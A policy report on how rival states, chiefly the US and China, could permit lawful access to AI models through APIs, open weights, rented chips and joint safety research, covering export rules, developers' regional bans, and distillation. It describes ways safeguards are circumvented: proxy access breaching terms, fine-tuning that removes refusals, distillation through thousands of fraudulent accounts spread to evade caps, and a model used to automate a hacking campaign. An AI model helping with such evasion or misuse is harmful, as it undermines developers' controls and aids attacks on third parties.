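# Lawful access to AI models between rival states: API use, public models and joint safety research

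## What access to an AI model is, and who permits it

The United States and China restrict each other's access to advanced artificial intelligence, while both say they want to reduce the dangers it poses to everyone. Short of a complete ban or an open market, one country could let people or companies in the other use certain AI models on terms set beforehand. Such access could take three forms. A developer can sell the use of a model that stays on its own servers, a developer can publish a model for anyone to download, or researchers from the two countries can work together on making AI safe. American governments have made similar decisions before, about the terms on which a rival might buy supercomputers, launch American satellites, use consumer software or learn how to lock a nuclear weapon.

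### From a chat window to the model itself

An AI model is a file of learned numbers, called weights, and the software that runs them on specialised chips. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run, alter and copy the model without the developer's involvement. Most commercial products let customers use the model without giving them the weights.

A chat application such as ChatGPT gives the least access to a model. The user types a message, and the developer's servers run the model and send back text. The user can learn what the model can do and save its answers, but only as fast as one person can type. The developer can log the exchange, block a request or close the account.

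An application programming interface, or API, gives software access to the same model. A customer's program can send thousands of requests an hour if the customer pays for them, so a company can build a product on the model or have it work through long tasks. A customer who collects enough answers can also use them to train another model, a technique called distillation. The developer can still inspect the traffic (unless it has promised a business customer not to keep it), limit it and cut it off. But the developer can see only which account the requests come from, so it may not know that a customer in Singapore is passing on requests for somebody in Beijing.

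Some developers also sell fine-tuning through the API. The customer uploads examples of the behaviour it wants, and the developer trains a private variant of the model on them for the customer to use. This gives the customer some control over how the model behaves. If nobody checks the examples, that includes whether it refuses dangerous requests. The variant stays on the developer's servers, and the developer can read the examples before training on them and delete the variant afterwards.

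Renting computing power is different because the provider need not supply a model. Customers run their own software on a cloud company's chips, and they can train a model there and download its weights. The company knows who pays, how many chips they use and for how long, but it usually knows much less about what they are computing. It can switch off the chips, but it cannot take back a model that a customer has already trained and downloaded.

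Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot supervise what happens to them after that. Whoever holds the weights can study them, retrain the model and remove its safeguards. The developer can attach a licence and perhaps sue over a breach, but it has no usage logs and cannot cut off access. Anyone with servers can also host the model and sell API access to it, so an American company can use a Chinese model without sending any requests to China.

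To learn why a model behaves as it does, safety researchers may want to record the activity in its network while it processes a request, compare versions from before and after safety training, or read the training data. They can do the first if they can download the model's weights. If the model is closed, the developer has to arrange all three, perhaps at a terminal on its own premises. Nobody has settled how much access is enough. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that the European Union's code of practice calls for "appropriate access" without defining it. It also finds that evaluators will need more access as models grow more sophisticated.

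Access to a model's internals can reveal more know-how than any other form of access, but a developer can control it better than a download. The developer can choose the researcher, monitor the session and end it, though it cannot take back what the researcher has learned. How much a form of access reveals is separate from how well the provider can supervise it, and supervision is often the part a cautious government can influence.

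### Whose permission makes it lawful

A single use of a model may need clearance under American export law, the developer's consent and the approval of the Chinese authorities, and each can be given or refused independently of the others.

American export control rests mainly on a 2018 statute administered by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department. The statute covers dual-use items, meaning goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Whether an export needs a licence depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and for what. *AI Export Controls*, an explainer from the American Action Forum, a Washington policy institute, describes licensing as a complex process that often involves the Departments of State, Defense and Energy.

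If an American university shows controlled technology or source code to a Chinese doctoral student in its own laboratory, the law treats that as an export to China, even though nothing has crossed a border. This is called a "deemed export", and the university may need a licence for it. According to RUSI, the order that the Commerce Department sent in June 2026 to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees.

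Export regulations generally do not cover published material. An exporter does not normally need a licence to share software or technology that is available to the public with no restriction on its further spread, and the regulations treat basic research that scientists intend to publish similarly. A Chinese company can therefore ordinarily download an American open-weight model without a licence from the US government. For the same reason, two universities can write a safety paper together, although the same people might need a licence to exchange unpublished code for a controlled technology.

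A US rule of January 2025 put closed model weights, which a developer keeps to itself, under export control for the first time, as Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) summarised at the time. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule, and never enforced it. The formal repeal came only in November 2026, and *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Holland & Knight, confirms that it removed the control on weights. The American control list therefore no longer has an entry for model weights. The US government can still restrict a particular model by writing to its developer, as it did in June, and it can restrict the chips.

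The developer's terms of service are a private contract that sets out where the company offers its model and what customers may not do with it. The leading American developers do not offer their models in China. Anyone who gets around the terms breaches that contract, and the usual penalty is a closed account. A company can also refuse to serve a customer when no export control applies.

China also restricts access to AI models. Since August 2023, companies that offer chatbots and similar services to the public in mainland China have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. These rules apply to suppliers, and largely not to companies that use a model only for their own research. MacCarthy (2026) wrote in July, in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, that China had approved no American model.

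A researcher in Shanghai might reach an American chatbot through a proxy server in a third country. If she has no tie to the military or to a company on an American blacklist, and no letter from the Commerce Department covers the model, there is probably no export violation, since the weights stay in the United States and no listed control covers the answers. She is still breaking the developer's terms. Under Chinese policy, her use falls somewhere between permitted and forbidden. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, reports that such use is popular among Chinese researchers and company experts and that the authorities tacitly tolerate it, although they had recently told users to remove Anthropic's models, citing flaws that would expose them to American surveillance.

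American companies face fewer obstacles to using Chinese models than Chinese companies face in using leading closed American ones, which they can reach only by getting around restrictions on access. Chinese developers have published many of their models as open weights, and as of late 2026 American companies can lawfully run them on their own machines. They use them widely, without a proxy and mostly without breaking anyone's rules. The main exception is in government, where the Pentagon and several other American agencies ban Chinese models from their own systems.

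### The November 2026 rule on overseas computing

The newest American restriction concerns rented chips. In October 2023 BIS barred the export of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but the rule did not expressly mention rental. Afterwards, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Chinese companies could not buy the best chips but could apparently rent time on them abroad, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of AI chips.

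The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence for that rental trade. The rule uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI because an executive order changed the government's vocabulary. Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). It is an interim final rule, so it is binding while the public can still comment on it. The comment period ends on 19 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

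Any permission that falls short of free access has to specify five things: who may use the technology, which version they may use, for what purpose, who monitors its use, and what ends the arrangement. A permission that fixes all five in advance is a bounded arrangement. A cloud contract and a supercomputer sale can be compared on the same five points. The November rule specifies all five, although it is a restriction with a licence attached and not an offer of access.

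The rule applies to companies headquartered in Macau or in a group of countries under an American arms embargo, which includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. These companies cannot avoid it by registering a subsidiary in Singapore. *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026), by the Chinese law firm AnJie Broad, explains that the rule does not depend on the nationality of founders or staff. According to Holland & Knight, the rule also covers a data centre whose non-Chinese customer trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one.

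Because of that last phrase, a firm in a third country could bring its data centre under a rule about chips by selling a Chinese company API access to a model run on rented American chips, if the volume is large enough.

The rule sets its limit for "which version" by computing power. A data centre needs a licence when it provides such companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100, long a standard chip for training AI, performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it has nearly 16,000 TPP. The threshold is therefore about 750 such chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same figure, citing TechCrunch. An ordinary business rents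 far fewer chips than that, but developers use far more to train a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time. Separate sites that work as one pool count together. AnJie Broad find it unclear, however, whether the 12 million applies to each customer or to all the Chinese customers of a data centre combined. If it applies to all of them combined, even modest users could exceed the threshold because of the data centre's other Chinese customers.

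This part of the rule requires no licence for chips that serve only "commercial recommender systems", the software that shops and social networks use to choose what to show people, as long as someone files a report. The Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) adds that a system containing a generative model does not qualify.

Private companies do the monitoring. Exporters must find out from the foreign data centre what checks it makes on its customers, and whether anyone in the listed countries owns or controls them. If the data centre cannot or will not say, BIS will presume that the exporter knew. These checks cover identity, ownership and the quantity of computing power, but not what a customer trains, so a licensed Chinese user's model could still surprise outsiders.

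A change of use can end an arrangement even after the chips are in place. If a data centre in Malaysia that has served local banks begins to rent capacity on this scale to a Chinese developer, it needs a licence from that point, even though no chips have moved. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days. VOA, the American government-funded broadcaster, reports that in guidance of 1 December BIS set the deadline for some of these operators at 17 February 2027 and repeated that it will decide case by case. AnJie Broad warns that an operator must hold the licence by that date; a pending application is not enough. Case-by-case review is milder than the "presumption of denial" that BIS applies to exports it means to refuse, so a licence is at least possible. As of early December the deadline stood, and it was unclear how generous the bureau would be.

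BIS also maintains that much of this trade was illegal all along. In its view, the 2023 wording already covered any data centre that gave more than half of its computing power to a Chinese company, and Holland & Knight report that it advises violators to report themselves. This is hard to reconcile with its May 2026 guidance, which told bona fide data centre operators that they need not stop, provided they were otherwise acting consistently with the regulations (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). The proviso may protect BIS's legal position, but it does little for an operator who took the guidance at face value. Anyone negotiating a bounded arrangement in future will remember that the terms can also change retroactively.

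### What access risks, and what refusal costs

Washington refuses access because it may speed up a rival and may help someone carry out an attack. There is some early evidence for the first concern. VOA reported that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, now brings out a major release roughly every six months, and that a person familiar with its operations said the gap could grow to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing power. A secondhand source also thought the new rule could delay the next model from Zhipu, another Chinese developer, into 2027. These forecasts are anonymous, and Zhipu's model was due in the month the rule took effect, so the rule can hardly account for the whole delay. It is still plausible that such limits slow developers down. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that limits on remote computing would have a major impact on the long first phase of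 training, in which a model acquires its basic abilities.

RUSI cites an attack in late 2025 in which, by Anthropic's account, a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model to automate most of a hacking campaign against about thirty targets. This is a fair argument against open access, but Anthropic could give that account because the model ran on its own servers, where it could see the traffic. If the group had used downloaded weights, the developer would have had no logs from which to reconstruct the campaign.

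Refusing users access reduces what the developer can see, because they go through proxies, where it sees requests but not who is making them, or turn to domestic models, where it sees nothing. Chan expects the gap between Chinese and American models to widen in the near term, but thinks the move to domestic chips could leave China's industry less exposed to foreign restrictions over time. If so, the November rule uses leverage that Washington will have less of later. A licence with conditions on monitoring would use that leverage differently, but only if Chinese companies still wanted the chips enough to accept the conditions.

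The other drawback concerns dangers that neither country can contain within its borders, such as a model that helps a terrorist make a biological weapon, or one that its own developer can no longer control. If the two sides cannot examine each other's models, each has to guess at the other's safeguards. MacCarthy proposes common safety standards and outside auditors who would test every model before release, including Chinese open-weight models, for cyber risk, biological weapons risk and loss of control. He considers security guarantees a condition of continued access. But such testing requires a fair amount of the access that is in dispute.

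These risks vary by use. When Congress was first considering limits on cloud computing and AI models, American Action Forum argued for restricting the core models but not low-risk commercial applications. A Chinese hospital's appointment software, for example, would be exempt. This distinction is harder to apply to a general-purpose API, because the same account can be used to book appointments and to look for flaws in a power company's network.

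## API access for Chinese companies: the rules of OpenAI and Anthropic

The developers' own rules keep most Chinese companies from buying API access to the leading American models. American export law would probably let a developer sell this access to an ordinary Chinese business today, unless a letter from the Commerce Department covered the model. OpenAI and Anthropic have both chosen not to sell it to Chinese customers, but they define a Chinese customer differently.

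### OpenAI looks at location

OpenAI sells its services only in places on a published list. In June 2024 the list had 188 countries and regions and left out mainland China, Hong Kong and Macau, according to Yicai Global's *US OpenAI to Block Access to Its AI Tools in China*. Chinese start-ups had nevertheless built products on the API. On 24 June OpenAI emailed users to say that from 9 July it would enforce its existing rule more strictly by doing more to block traffic from places not on the list. A spokeswoman called this "additional steps to block API traffic from regions where we do not support access", in a statement carried by BNN Bloomberg (2024). She gave no reason in that sentence, but Securities Times, a Chinese newspaper, thought that legal compliance and data security were probably among several.

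Alibaba and Zhipu, which sell competing models, posted notices encouraging the affected developers to switch. In *OpenAI's closed door boost to local LLM developers*, published in the state newspaper China Daily, Zhang (2024) conceded that some start-ups might suffer but thought OpenAI's block could push Chinese companies to innovate.

### Anthropic also looks at ownership

Anthropic already refused customers in China, but it found that Chinese companies were still buying Claude through subsidiaries registered elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (4 September 2025) therefore extended the ban to any company controlled by owners in a place where Anthropic does not sell, wherever the company operates. That includes companies "more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions".

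Anthropic's main reason was that the law in such places can compel a company to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, even if its staff object. A subsidiary might also use Claude to build something that ends up serving the military, or use Claude's answers to train a competing model by distillation. In the post, Anthropic also presents the rule as a way to make AI serve "democratic interests" and calls for strong export controls.

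An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the change would affect revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). The Financial Times also reported that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba were among the companies likely to lose access, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*.

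Suppose a company in Hangzhou sets up a software firm in Singapore and keeps 60 per cent of the shares, with local investors holding the rest. The firm has its office, staff and bank account in Singapore and sends its requests from there. Under a rule based only on location, it would count as a Singaporean customer and get access. But Anthropic would refuse it because a company headquartered in China owns more than half of it, even if it hired only Singaporeans or moved its servers to Ireland.

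If the Hangzhou parent sold shares until it held 45 per cent of the Singapore firm, the firm would fall below the threshold, but the rule might still cover it because Anthropic gives majority ownership as only one case of control. Anthropic could still refuse the firm if the parent appointed its board. A longer chain of ownership is harder to judge. If the parent owns 70 per cent of a London holding company that owns 60 per cent of the Singapore firm, the parent's share of the firm is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42 per cent. Yet the parent has a majority at each step and can probably decide what the firm does. The post does not specify whether to multiply the stakes or look for a majority at each step, but its emphasis on control suggests that Anthropic would refuse this firm too.

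Anthropic applies the ownership test in addition to its location test, so the Shanghai office of an American company cannot use Claude either. The November 2026 rule on rented chips is likewise based on ownership, up to the ultimate parent company. Anthropic claims to be the only large developer that restricts sales to Chinese-controlled companies abroad, according to The Insider, a Russian news site that relayed a Financial Times report in July 2026.

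Russian media reported a new ban on Claude in November 2026, when Anthropic's revised policies took effect. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) pointed out that the rule dated from the year before. The current version of the rule covers the chat application, the API and Claude models sold through cloud platforms and resellers, according to Kommersant's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России*. API customers accept the rule when they sign Anthropic's *Commercial Terms*, which make compliance with the list of supported regions a condition of use.

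Nationality is not supposed to affect access to Claude. The Geek's *Anthropic не вводила новый запрет на Claude для россиян* (2026) explains that a Russian citizen who lives in a supported country and works for an independent local company may use it. The same should hold for a Chinese citizen, but the rule may not be applied consistently. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) relays accounts from users who lost access after verifying a Chinese passport, and from others who kept it. These accounts are anecdotal, and some of those who lost access may have been ineligible for other reasons.

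Neither company's block is completely effective. The Financial Times found that companies linked to China had kept using Claude, and that Anthropic had closed some of the gaps. The newspaper's sources said this use broke Anthropic's terms but not American or Chinese law. If so, Anthropic has to enforce the rule largely by itself.

### What Microsoft kept open

Eligible Chinese businesses could still use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure cloud after OpenAI restricted API access in July 2024. Microsoft said that nothing had changed and that it would keep serving eligible customers in China from models running outside the country, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Won’t Follow OpenAI in Blocking China’s Access to AI Models*. Microsoft also said that OpenAI, as an independent company, made its own decisions. South China Morning Post's *Microsoft maintains AI services in Hong Kong, as OpenAI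 curbs API access* reports a matching statement from Microsoft's Hong Kong office.

The day after OpenAI announced its block, Microsoft China used its official WeChat account to encourage developers to move to Azure. Three customers of Azure China, which Microsoft runs with the local company 21Vianet, confirmed they still had access to OpenAI's models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Azure China offers Chinese businesses a loophole to OpenAI’s departure*.

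On 21 October 2024, Microsoft stopped offering the Azure OpenAI Service to individual developers in mainland China and kept only business customers, as Liu reported from the company's email in *Microsoft to Stop Azure OpenAI Service for Individual Developers in China*. Feng, in *Microsoft closes Azure subscription for individuals to access OpenAI in mainland China*, attributes the change to "local regulatory requirements", which suggests Chinese rather than American rules. The press accounts of the service date from 2024, so it is uncertain whether Microsoft still offers it to Chinese businesses in late 2026, or on what terms.

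In 2024, a Chinese company that could not buy an OpenAI model from OpenAI might still be able to buy it from Microsoft. The Azure service had some features of a bounded arrangement. Microsoft dealt only with businesses and kept the models outside China, which let it cut off access. But it did not publicly explain what made a customer eligible, which uses it allowed or how closely it monitored them.

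### What Beijing permits

China's 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services require a security assessment and registration for public chatbots. A Chinese bank that built a customer chatbot on Claude would need an approval that no American model has received. The rules would largely not apply if the bank's programmers used Claude only to write internal software.

Many Chinese programmers use Claude through intermediaries, with the tacit tolerance that MacCarthy describes. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* reports that Claude is popular with them even though some people in China call it "anti-China AI" because of the views of Anthropic's chief executive. Nobody has published official figures for how many Chinese users it has.

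On 8 July 2026 the National Vulnerability Database, which China's industry ministry runs, warned of what it called a security backdoor in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. It said a built-in monitoring mechanism could send a user's region and identity markers to remote servers without consent. Global Times' *China issues warning over backdoor security risks in Anthropic's AI coding tool* reports that the database told users to uninstall the affected versions or upgrade to one without the monitoring code, and advised organisations to watch their outgoing traffic more closely.

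The published warning was narrower than the general instruction against Anthropic's models that MacCarthy describes. It covered Claude Code versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196, released between April and late June, and allowed users to upgrade. Alibaba went further and banned its staff from using the tool from 10 July, according to CBS News' *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool*.

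The complaint had a basis in fact. *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks* (Chow, 2026) reports that Anthropic had confirmed the week before that it had hidden code in the tool to track users' locations. Thariq Shihipar, one of its engineers, called the code an experiment from March, meant to catch unauthorised resellers and prevent distillation. He said the company had since found stronger measures and was about to remove the code. Anthropic replied to the warning that people in China were not supposed to be using the product. Its terms do prohibit that use, but the reply does not address the point about consent.

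Chinese officials do not seem to want American models kept out altogether. The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*, citing Bloomberg, reports that they resent being denied access even for ordinary use. They have little leverage, since Anthropic does no business in China and a Chinese penalty would hardly hurt it.

China's proposed export controls also distinguish between using a model and possessing it. In October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce proposed controls on the country's most advanced AI technology, but said they would not cover access to certain services through APIs, websites and apps (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*). The same distinction could support American API sales to China.

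### Verified access and its difficulties

Under verified API access, a developer would sell access to named Chinese companies that had passed a check, for agreed purposes and with a record of their use. MacCarthy writes that Washington already reserves some American models for users it has approved, and that China is moving towards doing the same with its own best models.

A shipping company in Ningbo might want a model to answer foreign customers and fill in customs forms. It would first have to prove its identity and ownership, up to the ultimate parent, and name the employees who will hold accounts. The developer would check those names against American blacklists and ask about ties to the military. The contract would limit the company to logistics, cap the number of requests and forbid resale. The developer would log the traffic and look for requests unrelated to shipping. It could suspend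 the account over such requests, and would end the contract if the company refused to explain them or changed owners.

The model offered would depend on the customer. A shipping company with a clean record might get a fairly strong one. A Chinese network security firm, whose ordinary work is close to hacking, would get a weaker one or none.

Anthropic's argument about legal compulsion is the most serious objection to this. An identity check cannot show what an official might ask of a customer after the check is done. Anthropic's post names no particular Chinese law, but the concern applies whatever the details of the law. If officials took over the shipping company's account to look for flaws in a foreign port's computers, the developer might notice from the logs, since the requests would look nothing like customs forms. But the developer would not be able to tell if officials only asked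 the company for answers it had already saved.

How much this matters depends on the model. Officials could compel the company to hand over its account and the answers it had received, but not the model itself. They would gain little if the model were no better than one they could download from a Chinese developer, but then the shipping company would also have little reason to pay for it and submit to the checks. The arrangement makes sense only for models that Chinese businesses would want but that would give an intelligence service little it lacks. Which models qualify will change as Chinese models improve, so the permitted version would need regular review. For the models most capable at hacking or biology, Anthropic's objection probably holds.

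Checks also cost money. Tracing an owner through several countries takes about as much work for a small customer as for a large one, so verified access would suit big companies better than start-ups. But a cautious scheme would probably exclude ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, because they build their own models and could use their access for distillation. Verified access would therefore recover less than the revenue Anthropic says it gave up, and a developer might reasonably decide that the checks were not worth the trouble.

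Chinese users, or their government, may refuse to let an American company log their use. The complaint in the July warning was about monitoring without consent, which a contract stating what the developer records would address. Azure's business customers in China were already sending requests to models abroad in 2024, so some companies evidently accept that their data leaves the country.

A later dispute is harder to settle by contract. In September 2026 Anthropic alleged that two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Moonshot, had secretly passed their own users' requests on to Claude. The alleged requests included some from engineers working on a case-management system for a city police bureau and others involving footage from surveillance cameras near military sites. China's internet regulator then began to examine whether sensitive police, military and state-company data had reached American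 models, according to Asianet Newsable's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Reportedly Face China Scrutiny Over Anthropic Claims*, relaying a report in The Information. The regulator is concerned that the data left China at all, so getting users' consent would not resolve the problem.

A list of permitted sectors would help with this, because both governments want to exclude the Chinese police and army, Washington to deny them American models and Beijing to keep their data off American servers. Neither government should object much to a shipping company using a model for its customs forms. Beijing would still have to believe that the developer records only what the contract says it does, and Anthropic would have some trouble persuading it of that after the hidden code in Claude Code.

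## Distillation: where paid use of a model becomes copying

The shipping company in Ningbo would buy a model's answers to fill in customs forms, but a Chinese AI developer could buy answers from the same model to train a competing one. In both cases the American developer sees a paying customer sending questions, so a lawful API channel needs a way to permit the first use and exclude the second.

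### How one model learns from another

Suppose a company wants a small model that answers tax questions well. It collects several thousand such questions and sends them to a stronger model, called the teacher. It keeps the good answers and trains its own model, the student, on these question-answer pairs. The training software has the student predict each answer one word at a time, and adjusts the student's weights slightly so that the teacher's word becomes more likely. After enough examples, the student can also answer tax questions that were not in the collection.

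Google researchers developed distillation in 2015 for image and speech recognition, according to Toner's April *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). Toner heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board. In the early version, the student model learned from all the probabilities the teacher model assigned. If the teacher rated a photograph 90 per cent likely to show a dog and 9 per cent likely to show a wolf, the student also learned that dogs look like wolves. An API customer usually gets only the finished text, so distillation now mostly means having one model write training data for another. American developers routinely do this with their own models. Google's cheap Gemini Flash models, for example, are distilled from larger Gemini models.

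Distillation can use a small amount of data. In a 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and having a smaller OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models, according to a Reuters investigation carried by The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. The researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

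The student never receives the teacher's weights. Toner testified that distillation can speed up or replace some phases of building a model but cannot steal a whole model. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) says that the network's design and the engineering that makes it cheap to run do not transfer either. Even the teacher's skills may not transfer. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, a March 2026 memo from an American think tank, notes that the teacher's answers can interact unpredictably with what the student has already learned and do not always improve the student.

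The student may also lack the teacher's safeguards. The teacher's answers to programming questions contain no refusals to help with a weapon, so training on them does not teach the student to refuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) makes this the main security argument against unauthorised distillation. The student's developer could add its own safeguards, but the teacher's developer cannot make it do so.

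### Accusations and denials in 2026

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic published accusations of distillation in February 2026. Anthropic, which gave the most detail, said on 23 February that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had made more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000, or roughly 1 per cent, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three.

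Both the figures and the judgement that the traffic was for training come from Anthropic. Anthropic said it had used network addresses and account data to link each campaign to a developer "with high confidence", and that in some cases other companies had seen the same actors. None of the three developers had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation.

By early April the three American companies were exchanging information on suspected distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit they had founded with Microsoft in 2023 to work on safety. They shared little, which Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, citing Bloomberg, attributes to doubts about what antitrust law lets competitors tell each other. Toner had heard in private conversations that company lawyers were advising restraint, and asked the Justice Department to issue guidance.

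Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, took up the accusation on 23 April in a memorandum to federal agencies. He accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of industrial-scale distillation, according to PBS News' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (2026). He promised to share intelligence with American developers, work with them on defences and "explore a range of measures" against those responsible. He also accepted that distillation has legitimate uses, including in building open-weight models, as IAPS noted in a second memo. The State Department then reportedly told its diplomats to raise the matter abroad and sent Beijing a formal message. The Chinese embassy in Washington had already denied the accusations, according to TechRadar, and said Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property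 rights".

In June Anthropic told senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude between April and June, according to *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026).

US Commerce Department officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators at meetings in Chengdu in July. Three people familiar with the talks told Reuters that the Americans had warned that some collection of model output could amount to intellectual-property theft. The Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting in cases of theft but made no concrete commitments, according to a US official. The offer committed Beijing to little, because no court had clearly settled when distillation is theft. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, used the same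 test that month when he wrote that sanctions would be "on the table" for covert campaigns that "cross the line into IP theft". Neither government had defined when distillation becomes theft, although both used theft as the limit.

On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named six Chinese companies: the three from February plus Alibaba, StepFun and Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the agencies claimed that the companies had extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) since 2024. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew.

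Two days later, Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on misuse it had disrupted since December 2025. The report contained the largest count so far, nearly 200 million exchanges. According to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), Anthropic attributed 151 million of them to Alibaba and 23 million to Moonshot, both between May and July. It attributed another 12.1 million to DeepSeek in two weeks of July, and 3.4 million to Zhipu in June and July.

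Anthropic's counts are hard to compare. The June letter and the September report cover overlapping months, but the report lists about five times as many Alibaba exchanges from a seventh as many accounts. Traffic may have risen sharply in July, or Anthropic may have traced more of it later or grouped the accounts differently. The September total also appears to include requests that DeepSeek and Moonshot allegedly passed on from their own users. If so, some of these exchanges were unauthorised resale, and the total may overstate how many answers anyone used for training.

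### How much the copying mattered

Reuters' November investigation provides evidence that does not come from the American developers. Its reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. They found that distillation had spread from research into industry, with software to automate it and specialist workers to prepare the training material. In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers described using two OpenAI models to write material in languages other than Chinese for training smaller Qwen models. Alibaba did not respond to Reuters' request for comment.

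The researchers described much of this work openly. It is good evidence that Chinese developers train on American output, but it does little to confirm Anthropic's claim of fraudulent accounts on a vast scale. The government documents encourage distillation to make AI cheaper for factories, but do not tell companies to distil American models.

The American agencies called distillation the "core" of these companies' strategy and "not merely a supplement", in a passage CyberScoop quoted. A US official told Reuters it was the main reason Chinese models had caught up so far. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers disagreed and also credited engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Toner had told the Senate in April that the public evidence did not settle the question, but that distillation was unlikely to be the only factor or even the main one.

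Recent delays offer some evidence of whether Chinese developers depend on answers from American models, since a developer that didn't need them would lose little when it stopped getting them. More effective safeguards against distillation partly caused the delay to Zhipu's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters. Another source said safeguards had also slowed Moonshot, which had begun distilling models from Google and Meta instead. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* carries both accounts. In July, Moonshot had told a Chinese newspaper that Kimi K3's performance came from changes to the model's architecture, and denied that distillation explained it.

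The sources are anonymous, and trouble getting chips could also explain some of the delay. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that measures against distillation would first affect the smaller releases between flagships, because developers use other models' answers mainly to refine a model they have already trained. Yet Zhipu put out such a release, GLM-5.4, the same week Reuters reported the flagship's delay. Answers from American models probably helped these companies keep to their schedules, but the delays do not show that the companies' models depended on those answers.

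### Why a cap on requests would not separate the two uses

The February figures suggest that limiting how many requests each account can make would fail. The 16 million exchanges were spread across 24,000 accounts, or about 667 per account. Anthropic did not publish how long the campaigns lasted, but that would be about 22 exchanges a day over one month, or seven a day over three months. Many office workers ask a chatbot more than that, so a cap low enough to stop the average account in the campaigns would also stop many ordinary customers.

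The September figures for Alibaba look very different. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) gives just over 3,500 accounts for the 151 million exchanges. That is about 43,000 per account, or some 470 a day over the three months. A cap could catch an account like that, but it would also catch a retailer whose customer-service software answers 500 people a day.

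Verified identity would help because the developer could add up the use across all of one owner's accounts. MiniMax's alleged 13 million exchanges would then show up as coming from a single customer, and the developer could ask that customer to explain them. The developer could set the limit per company, based on its business, so that a bank would get a higher limit than a dental practice.

Identity is much less useful against small collections. The 5,000 answers in the Shanghai paper equal the traffic of about eight average accounts from the February campaigns, and an honest business could easily send that many requests in a day.

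Anthropic therefore also looks at the requests accounts send. It treats heavy traffic concentrated in a few areas, repetitive requests and content particularly valuable for training as signs of distillation. The shipping company would also show the first two signs, because it sends thousands of nearly identical customs forms. The developer could distinguish it by comparing the content of its requests with the purpose stated in the contract.

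### What the law covers

Contract law covers distillation most directly. OpenAI's terms restrict using its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's restrict training competing systems without permission. The American developers regard the February campaigns as breaches of these terms, but a judgment against a company in Beijing would be hard to collect.

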